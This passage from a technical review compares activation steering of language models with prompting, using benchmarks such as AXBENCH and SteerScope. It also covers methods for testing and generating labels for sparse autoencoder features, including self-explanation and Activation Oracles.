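| SAE features | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Each layer has its own 500 concepts, so prompting's score varies between columns even though prompting doesn't act at a layer. On the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored nearly as high as prompting at layer 10. On the 9B model, prompting scored about 50% higher than on the 2B model, while ReFT-r1 did no better.

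An overall score is either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most 17% of the answers steered with SAE features scored above 0. With prompting, at least 45% did.

### The low score for SAE features

The AXBENCH concepts are SAE feature labels, and a wrong label lowers only the SAE's score. If a feature labelled "medical terms" really represents Latin word endings, injecting it makes the model produce Latin endings and scores 0, but the other methods still learn the concept from examples of medical terms.

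A rough calculation shows how much of the gap bad labels could explain. Suppose that a share p of the labels are wrong, that features with wrong labels always score 0, and that the others average s:

(1 − p) · s = 0.165

For s to equal the difference in means' 0.239, 31% of the labels would have to be wrong. For s to match ReFT-r1, 70% would have to be wrong, and to match prompting, 82%. Bad labels could therefore plausibly explain the gap to the difference in means, but they would have to be very common to explain the other two gaps. AXBENCH shows that searching feature labels and injecting the match steers poorly, but it doesn't show that SAEs lack features that steer well.

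Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to find such features by relabelling them. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". In their test, a feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. For each feature and tag, they tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the highest value of

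F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make w about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten misses. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

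The relabelled features scored about as high on several forums when injected into Gemma-2-9B as LoRA had in AXBENCH, but prompting with the same tags did better.

Besides changing the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features instead of adding them, tried 20 strengths, and used 20 instructions per feature with repeated cross-validation. They state that AXBENCH used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues had chosen one for each concept. The changes in procedure seem to explain little of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features with their original labels through the new procedure, the scores were about as low as in AXBENCH. Choosing the features also helped, since the chosen ones steered better than random ones even under their original labels.

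The match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LoRA scores come from AXBENCH's concepts and nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than it had in AXBENCH, probably because tags such as "baseball" are easier concepts than most feature labels, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The comparison with prompting on concept scores is more convincing, because prompting and feature steering used the same tags and instructions. The relabelled features came close to prompting on these scores, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from relevance and fluency.

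The procedure also starts from the features and keeps those with the clearest matches, so a user who starts from a concept may find no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

### Better-trained vectors

Other researchers responded to AXBENCH by changing how they train the vector or set its strength.

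*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training objective called RePS. It trains the model to prefer a response with the concept over one without it when the injection promotes the concept, and the reverse when the injection suppresses it. The ordinary objective only makes responses with the concept more probable. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed all the methods trained with the ordinary objective and narrowed the gap with prompting, but prompting still performed better.

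*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. The best version also takes as input the steered model's hidden states on the user's prompt, so the vector can differ between prompts. Sun and colleagues trained one network on many concepts at once, using responses from AXBENCH.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) starts from the idea that a prompt changes some hidden states much more than others. Its method, PSR, therefore lets the strength vary by token:

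hₜ → hₜ + α · g(hₜ) · v

Here hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and the learned function g sets the size of the injection at that token. Training adjusts g and v so that the steered hidden states resemble those of a model given a written instruction to include the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) also varies the strength with the context, because a fixed strength that works well on the tuning prompts may fail on new ones.

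Yang and colleagues tested RePS, HyperSteer and PSR under the same conditions in SteerScope, the evaluation suite from their October 2026 paper. They took 500 concepts from AXBENCH but generated new training examples with DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how much each method raised the overall score above the unsteered model's, on 50 of the concepts with 20 English instructions each.

| Method | Gain on Gemma-2-2B | Gain on Gemma-2-9B |
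|---|---|---|
| PSR at every layer | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| PSR at one layer | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| SAE features | 0.07 | 0.08 |

PSR at every layer, which Yang and colleagues call A-PSR, beat prompting on both models, even though it is trained to imitate a prompt. This is probably because it worked best at steering factors that exaggerate the prompt's effect. A factor of 1 should roughly reproduce that effect, but A-PSR scored best at 2 on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger.

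These results also bear on the worry that GPT-4o mini favoured methods trained on its own texts. In SteerScope, GPT-4o mini judged the answers but didn't write the examples, and the difference in means still beat the SAE features on both models. The problem of bad labels remains, because the concepts are still feature labels.

A-PSR needs a lot of data to keep its lead. With only 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, its average gain was 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for prompting. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding in this test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. HyperSteer and the difference in means kept more of their effect with few examples.

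### Eleven side effects instead of two

The AXBENCH overall score includes only two side effects of steering, lost relevance and lost fluency. Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects. The other four are the concept score and measures of how well steering carries over to other languages, how much it depends on the number of training examples, and how much it depends on which examples are chosen.

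| Area | What it tests | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency | LLM judge |
| Abilities | Relevance to the instruction | LLM judge |
| | Knowledge (MMLU) and language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Probabilities of the answer options |
| | Easy maths problems (MATH) | Exact answer |
| | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Program |
| Safety and reliability | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones (JailbreakBench) | LLM judge |
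| | Social bias with and without enough context to answer (BBQ), and truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Probabilities of the answer options |

Yang and colleagues ran the cheaper tests with vectors for all 500 concepts. They used 50 concepts for SuperGLUE, MATH, IFEval and JailbreakBench.

At its best overall score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its composite loss, the average loss across all eleven metrics, was 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, or 11% and 12% of the range of an average test. No steering method, at any strength, beat prompting on both concept score and composite loss.

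A-PSR can win in AXBENCH but not here because the overall score increases greatly when A-PSR brings out the concept but doesn't measure most of the damage it does. The two methods changed the three ratings as follows on the larger model, using the 50 concepts from the table of gains:

| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

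A-PSR reduced relevance and fluency more than prompting did, but it still scored higher overall because more of its answers included the concept, and an answer without the concept gets an overall score of 0.

The drops in relevance and fluency are also a small part of the total loss. They contribute about 0.014 to A-PSR's composite of 0.12, after dividing by the ratings' range of 2 and averaging over eleven metrics. Nearly nine tenths of the loss must therefore come from the nine tests that AXBENCH doesn't include, or about three quarters on the smaller model. These are estimates, because the ratings and the composite come from different sets of concepts, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

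The AXBENCH judges can miss such damage because they score whether an answer is on topic and reads well. A maths answer with the wrong number can therefore get full marks. AXBENCH also stops answers at 128 tokens, while MATH and IFEval allow up to 1,024, which gives an injection at every token more opportunity to disrupt the text.

Prompting has another advantage in these tests. Five of the eleven metrics depend only on which answer option the model assigns the highest probability. A prompted model can't mention golf when choosing between A and B, so the instruction may have little effect, but an injection changes the hidden states either way. This advantage is real if the user wants the concept only where it fits. But someone who knows that a task is multiple choice could turn the steering off, and the composite score doesn't account for that.

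A-PSR makes the model express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but it also does more harm to the model's other abilities, so the result doesn't mean that prompting is better overall. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to keep using steering, since a user can turn up the strength to get more of the concept than a prompt delivers.

Yang and colleagues also tested a blunter prompt, a fixed instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. On the larger model, this raised the concept score by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR did, and improved fluency a little, but relevance fell by 0.51. On the smaller model, it worked less well than the prompts DeepSeek wrote for each concept.

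### Other ways of weighing the losses

Weighting the eleven metrics equally in the composite is also a choice. Five of them concern safety and reliability, so those five make up 45% of the composite, while fluency makes up 9%. To test whether the weights mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and counted how often prompting remained unbeaten, meaning that no other combination of method and strength had both a higher concept score and a smaller weighted loss.

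| Random weights | Unbeaten on Gemma-2-2B | Unbeaten on Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few tests | 88.6% | 92.1% |

Prompting loses to steering only when a few tests are given most of the weight, and even then rarely. The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, because its single setting competes with more than 250 combinations of method and strength, some of which will do well by luck. Yang and colleagues did find steering methods that beat prompting on individual tests, so a user who cares about one ability should still check it separately.

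The composite divides each loss by the full range of the test rather than by the model's score before steering, and changing the weights doesn't correct this. If a small model solves 20% of the maths problems and steering reduces that to zero, the loss counts as only 0.2, although the ability is gone. The composite therefore understates damage to abilities that were already weak. Yang and colleagues suspect that such floor effects hid shared damage on the 2B model, where the ranking of methods varied more from one side effect to another than it did on the 9B model.

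Refusals of harmless requests were an exception even on the 9B model, as the ranking of methods on this measure correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings on most others. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests after steering may have improved, or it may just refuse fewer requests of every kind, so the figure is hard to interpret without the share of harmful requests that get unsafe answers.

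### Small gains from weak injections

Some weak injections slightly improved scores on the side-effect tests. Yang and colleagues checked whether any small disturbance would do this by reversing the vectors and repeating the MMLU test on Gemma-2-2B. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the vectors' direction mattered. The researchers conclude that the injected concepts overlap with the ability the test measures.

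The approximation for small injections predicts this reversal. If a weak push changes the logits by α(v · g), changing the sign of v changes the sign of the effect. The reversal rules out random disturbance as the source of the benefit, but it doesn't identify which part of the vector helps. The main MMLU results average over 500 largely unrelated concepts, and it's unlikely that most of them help with exam questions. The vectors may instead share something that helps, such as the style of the positive training texts. Comparing them with the random control vectors wouldn't reveal this, because the controls come from mixed groups of positive and negative examples, in which a shared style cancels out.

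### Steering in other languages

Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them on English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. On the smaller model, most methods brought out the concept about as well in the other four languages as in English, but the text was worse. Each pair of figures in the table gives the change in English, then the average change in the other four languages.

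| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

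FLAS, which moves the hidden state in several small steps instead of adding one vector, was the clearest exception, losing more than half of its concept gain. Of the 13 methods whose English gain was large enough to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. One possible cause is that a vector made from English texts captures some English along with the concept, which would harm a Korean answer more than an English one. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

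On the larger model, three activation methods kept a larger share of their English gain in other languages than prompting did, but two of them had small gains to begin with. The linear probe kept 123%, with a gain of 0.21 in English and 0.26 in the other languages. LAT, which takes the first principal component of differences between examples, kept 102% of a gain of 0.11. A-PSR kept 96% and prompting 95%, which are too close to distinguish. A-PSR's larger gain in the other languages, 1.13 against 0.98 for prompting, is a more useful result.

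### Losses in other studies

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses from steering with learned features. It tested a method called Auto Steer on two Llama models.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Coherence without steering | Coherence with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 66% | 46% | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| Llama-70B | 87% | 73% | 4.94 | 3.89 |

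The larger model lost less performance, but its 14-point drop would still rule out most practical uses. Auto Steer changed the behaviours it targeted. Prompting changed them only modestly but left performance at the level of the unsteered model, and Sprejer and colleagues judged it the best overall balance. They tested one steering method on one benchmark and one family of models, so their results don't show whether all feature steering reduces performance.

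Two other benchmarks from 2026 cover side effects that AXBENCH leaves out. SteeringSafety, by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, measures how steering one safety-related behaviour changes others, across nine areas of safety. FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding, Hu and colleagues, tests whether steering still works when conditions change and whether the model keeps its abilities. Yang and colleagues point out that FaithSteer-BENCH doesn't measure side effects on language quality or safety, and that it tests each method at a single setting. If a model's abilities drop sharply at that setting, the result doesn't show whether a slightly weaker injection would have avoided most of the loss.

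### Where prompting's lead may not hold

Most of these comparisons use small models, and the Gemma 2 models in AXBENCH and SteerScope date from 2024. It is unclear from these two benchmarks whether steering falls further behind prompting as models grow. In AXBENCH, prompting did much better on the larger model, while ReFT-r1 did no better. In SteerScope, A-PSR gained 0.23 points from the 2B model to the 9B model, RePS gained 0.25 and prompting gained 0.18.

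The figure for RePS is hard to interpret, though, because Yang and colleagues applied single-layer methods at layer 20 of both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In AXBENCH, the difference in means scored much better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20, so the late layer may have lowered the scores of single-layer methods on that model. A-PSR doesn't have this problem because it acts at every layer.

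Which method steers best depends at least as much on the kind of concept as on the size of the model. AXBENCH suits prompting very well, because the prompt tells the model to mention the concept and the judge then looks for mentions of it. When Xenos and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, prompting beat their projected vector on AXBENCH but lost to it on three other tasks.

| Task | Unsteered | Prompting | Projected vector |
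|---|---|---|---|
| AXBENCH concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Truthfulness (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotions (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

Prompting lowered the truthfulness score (the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones) below that of the unsteered model. On Qwen3-8B, prompting came within a point of the projected vector on personality (85.8 against 86.3) but trailed it on emotions (66.3 against 80.1). The comparison was uneven, however, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings for each concept but used a short fixed instruction for prompting. A carefully written prompt for each emotion might close some of the gap.

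Prompting also looks weaker when the goal is to keep something out of the text. Macocco and colleagues found that it reduced toxicity less than the steering methods did. RePS kept concepts suppressed under adversarial prompts that defeated an instruction to avoid those concepts. Such prompts work by competing with the text of the instruction, and an injection adds no text for them to compete with.

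Some features also can't be prompted for, because they have no reliable label to put into an instruction. A prompt that names the supposed concept would bring it out whether or not the feature represents it, so only injecting the feature tests its effect on the text.

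## Using injection to test what a feature means

If a feature has the label "medical terms", and injecting it fills an answer with diagnoses and dosages, the label seems to be right. Jørgensen and Hansen make this argument explicitly. A label based on the texts that activate a feature can depend on the dataset those texts came from. Steering is a causal experiment, so they argue that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label. The argument runs as follows:

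1. A feature has the label L.
2. If L is right, injecting the feature should make the text express L.
3. The text does express L.
4. So L has gained support.

The amount of support depends on how often the text would express L even if the label were wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(text expresses L | L is right) / P(text expresses L | L is wrong)

Suppose that injecting a feature labelled L produces text that expresses L 60% of the time when the label is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Finding L in the text then multiplies the odds that the label is right by 6. If a lenient judge finds L in 40% of the texts from wrongly labelled features, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

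The argument can fail in several ways. A feature may detect L without producing it. A very strong injection may have an effect that the feature never has in ordinary text. Many other vectors might also have produced L. A judge who knows to look for L may see it where it isn't.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues replaced the SAE feature that each label came from with the one that best detected the concept in their training examples. This raised the average AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means, but its steering score was only 0.098, compared with 0.239 for the difference in means.

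A small example shows how a perfect detector can be a poor steering vector. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries:

h = s·(1, 1) + t·(0, 1)

Here s is the strength of the concept and t is the strength of something unrelated, such as a formal tone. The first entry of h always equals s, so a probe with w = (1, 0) detects the concept perfectly. But

(1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1)

so injecting w raises the concept by 1 and also lowers the formality by 1.

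Each SAE feature has separate encoder and decoder vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading from the residual stream and the decoder as writing to it. Most feature labels describe what the encoder responds to, but steering injects the decoder direction.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both start from the 20 tokens that the decoder direction promotes most according to the logit lens, the technique that Xenos and colleagues used to list their vectors' top tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they inject the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. They then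 compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the injection minus P without it.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.822 and an output score close to zero. Injecting it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. A third feature had "contact" at the top of its list but made the model write about "lenses".

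A judge looking for "primary" or "contact" would count two of these injections as failures, although the labels correctly describe what the features detect. Someone who saw only the steered text would label the first feature "school", which misdescribes what activates it.

A feature's role depends partly on its layer. In the Gemma 2 models, Arad and colleagues found mostly high input scores in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the features' weights with the model's token vectors. In Gemma 2, the same comparison showed many features aligned with particular words in both the early and the late layers. One likely reason is that Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so an early feature can seem to promote a word it only responds to. A logit-lens list for an early feature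 is therefore weak evidence of what the feature will make the model write.

Arad and colleagues also tested whether dropping features with low output scores improves steering on AXBENCH. The table shows the average overall scores on Gemma-2-9B.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
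| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues published, 0.191 and 0.140. The strictest filter raised their own unfiltered average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from methods tested on all concepts.

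Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, report that removing the output-score filter from their procedure made only a modest difference. Features chosen only for how well they predicted forum tags still steered well. This surprised the researchers, because a correlation doesn't guarantee a causal effect.

The conflict with AXBENCH may come from how the studies measured detection. Jørgensen and Hansen set a threshold on the share of active tokens, which favours features that stay active throughout a text on a subject. Wu and colleagues used the highest activation on any single token, and a feature that detects only one word can score well on that measure. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could discard weak matches. Neither study tested these explanations.

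### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole SAEs instead of single features. They trained 30 SAEs for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), using five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

The interpretability score came from SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. An LLM judge writes a description of a feature from example texts, then uses that description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so it measures how well the descriptions match what features detect. The steering score was AXBENCH's overall score, averaged over 100 features from each SAE.

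The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.543 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among those with about 520, it was −0.219, which is not clearly different from zero.

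Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its top next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. With these features, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.082, and its confidence interval included zero.

They report that their selection method beats selection by output score by 52.52%. That figure is the difference between the two methods' gains over unselected features, 127.6% and 75.1%. Based on the average scores in the paper, the advantage is about 30%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may inflate the result.

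The drop in correlation doesn't show whether an individual feature with an accurate label steers better than one with a poor label. The interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, while the new steering score covers only the selected features. The confidence intervals before and after selection also overlap, so the drop itself may be due to chance.

### Strong injections and substitute vectors

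A successful injection may depend on an activation far above the feature's range in ordinary text. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. Suppose a feature normally has values between 5 and 50, and its concept appears only when an injection raises it to 500. The output then reflects how later layers respond to an extreme vector, which may differ from what the feature does at 20. An evaluator can check whether strengths within the normal range make the concept's words more probable, even if the generated text doesn't change.

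Another way to stay within the normal range is to remove a feature where it is already active. Liu and Deng did this with features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They set each feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a feature of matched norm that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens.

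Across 16 sets of comparisons, removing the coherent feature had a larger effect than removing the control feature in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for control features. This is good evidence that the coherent features affect particular words, at least in the texts that activate them most. The comparisons don't test broader labels such as "cold weather".

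Even an injection of normal strength doesn't show that the model uses this feature to represent L. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the direction that produces medical text. Injecting the vector at strength 10 moves the hidden state 3 units along that direction, as far as injecting the direction itself at strength 3 would. The vector also adds a lot of other content, but the medical terms may still appear.

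*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that SAE features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. It connects this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. If one feature represents drugs and another symptoms, both may pass an injection test for "medical terms", even though that label is too broad for either.

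### Scoring labels by their effects

Researchers have used interventions to test labels since at least 2023, when Huang and colleagues showed that neurons with published descriptions lacked causal influence on the concepts described. In 2024, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues used intervention to evaluate interpretability methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that this evaluation measured how effectively the methods steer models rather than the accuracy of their descriptions.

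Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, score a label by comparing text with and without the injection. A scoring model computes how probable the label is after each text:

S = average of [log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | unsteered text)]

If S is 3, the label is typically about 20 times more probable after the steered text. A strong enough injection can make almost any label score well, because the model produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed KL divergence, which measures how far the injection moves the next-token distribution from the original.

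The score was tested on features from layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with labels based on the effects of injecting them. These labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones, and the features scored higher than those of an SAE with random weights. Injecting one feature made the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description.

Paulo and colleagues also labelled features from the texts that activated them, and tested how well those labels identified the activating tokens. The correlation between the two kinds of score was slightly negative. This suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe may have effects that are easier to describe. It doesn't show that accurate labels of a feature's inputs are bad at predicting its steering effects, because each score used its own label.

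### A matching test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turn the evaluation into a multiple-choice question. They inject the labelled feature and two random features into the same model, adjusting the strengths so all three injections change its next-token distribution by the same average amount. For each feature, the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", at four strengths. The judge sees the label and the three sets of 12 texts, and picks the set that best fits the label. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

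They ran this test on about 2,000 residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, with labels from three sources.

| What the label was based on | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 49.2% |
| Tokens that the decoder direction promotes (logit lens) | 56.5% |
| Tokens whose logits change most after injection | 54.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points. All three are well above chance, but some of the correct matches are lucky guesses. Suppose the judge recognises a share k of the features and guesses on the rest. For the usual labels, based on activating texts, this gives

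k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.492,  so k ≈ 0.24

The judge would then have recognised only about 24% of the features from their usual labels and about 35% from the logit-lens labels. The failures could be due to wrong labels, the short length of the texts (at most 25 tokens each), or features whose effects are hard to describe.

The usual input-based labels did better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and combinations of labels worked best overall. For example, one feature is active on texts about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so a label covering only its inputs or only its outputs would be incomplete. In a manual comparison of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the input-based and output-based labels were similar for only 41 and had no clear connection for 13.

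A single correct match is weak evidence that a feature's label is right. If a right label leads to a correct match 80% of the time and a wrong one a third of the time, a correct match multiplies the odds that the label is right by only 2.4. Suppose an evaluator runs 12 matches, with new texts and new comparison features each time. Guessing would give four correct matches on average, and eight or more only 1.9% of the time, so eight correct matches would be good evidence that the label describes the text better than chance. But if the evaluator tests 1,000 wrong labels this way, about 19 will still get eight or more right by luck.

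A label can also pass this test without being precise. If a feature represents Latin word endings, text steered with it may look more medical than text about football or text full of commas, and the label "medical terms" would then pass. In a stricter test, the judge sees one set of steered texts and chooses between several related labels, such as "medical terms", "Latin word endings" and "biology".

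### Controls for a single label

The same idea works for concept scores. In this invented example, a judge rates four kinds of text for two labels on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Text | "Medical terms" | "Sports" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Steered with a random vector | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Steered with the sports feature | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Steered with the medical feature | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Injecting the medical feature raises the medical score by 0.7 compared with a random vector and leaves the sports score unchanged. If it had also raised the sports score to 1.0, the judge might just be finding whatever concept it is asked about in any disrupted text. Injecting the sports feature tests whether a different meaningful feature also raises the medical score.

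The random vector should have at least the same norm as the medical feature's injection, so that a larger norm can't explain the result. But random vectors often disturb a model less than learned vectors of the same norm, so a stricter comparison also matches how much the injections change the next-token distribution, as in the two intervention tests above.

An evaluator can also hide the target label from the judge entirely. The judge describes what a set of steered texts has in common, and a person or a second model compares this description with the label. This is harder than a matching test because the judge has to come up with the concept itself. Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that a judge that knew the label still gave several texts 0 for the concept when they fitted the label or came close to it. Hiding the label avoids this error.

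If an injection fails all of these tests, the label may still be right about what activates the feature. The injection may have been too weak, or the feature may affect the model in a way that a few sentences don't reveal. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to without promoting any particular word. An evaluator can separately test whether the label describes what activates the feature by writing sentences that should activate it and sentences that shouldn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five of each for every label, and counted the label as correct if the sentences that should activate the feature produced the higher average activation.

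## Asking the model to describe an injected feature

In the tests in the previous section, researchers infer a feature's meaning from its effect on text about other things. Researchers also inject a feature while asking the model about the injection itself, and score the answer as a report. If a feature represents sadness, turning a story sad counts as successful steering, but a mournful answer fails as a report unless it states that the feature has to do with sadness.

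### Replacing a word with a vector

In the placeholder method, the researcher writes a question such as "What is the meaning of X?" and replaces the hidden state at "X" in a chosen layer with αd, where d is the feature's decoder direction and α is the scale. The model then answers the question as usual. If d represents diseases, a good answer would be "X refers to an illness or medical condition".

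The model processes "X" as an ordinary letter until the chosen layer, so by then attention has already carried some information about the letter to later tokens. Injecting at the embedding layer avoids this, but a vector from layer 20 may be very unlike an embedding.

The method dates from 2024. In January of that year, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, in *Patchscopes* (2024), described a general version:

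h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

Here h(i, ℓ) is the state at token i and layer ℓ while a model processes one text. It replaces the state h̄(i*, ℓ*) while the same model or a different one processes a second text. The function f adapts the state to its new place, for example by rescaling it. *Superscopes* (2025), which amplifies features before patching them in, describes SelfIE, another early method, as developing the same approach for a variety of tasks.

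*Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, August 2024) applied the method to single features with the question "What does X mean?". The model under study, such as Gemma 2B, writes the descriptions itself, so the method doesn't need a larger model like GPT-4. These descriptions have different errors from automatic labels, so the researchers suggest reading both.

They also found that the scale significantly affects the quality of the description and is hard to choose automatically. One simple rule is to give the vector the same norm as the state it replaces, but that isn't necessarily the best scale for the feature. Trying several scales and keeping the description closest to the existing label would inflate the result, just as reporting the best of several steering strengths does.

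A good way to score a description is to treat it as a new label and test whether it predicts which texts activate the feature. Comparing it with the feature's existing label is easier but less reliable, because that label may be wrong. Even an accurate description may contain more than the vector did, because later layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn. For example, a vector that carries only "Paris" might produce a description that mentions the capital of France. Asking the same question with an unaltered "X" and with random vectors shows how often the judge accepts a description that the feature did not influence.

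### Models trained to read activations

The model in these early methods had no training for the task. It relied on its general ability to generate text, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a little fine-tuning significantly improved the descriptions. They also found that a model described its own features better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. They call this advantage "privileged access".

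Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already computes with its own kind of activations, while another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage is useful for labelling features, but it doesn't show that the model inspects itself in any special way.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trains only a small adapter on pairs of vectors and labels, instead of fine-tuning the whole model. The adapted vector replaces the placeholder's embedding. Since the labels are the training target, the adapter may learn their faults, such as a focus on individual words.

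In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned with LoRA on three kinds of task: answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. The oracles could also answer kinds of question quite different from those in their training data.

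An oracle usually receives activations from a whole stretch of text rather than a single feature. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles based on Qwen3-8B received one vector per token of the source text, each added to the hidden state at its own placeholder. The study reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it.

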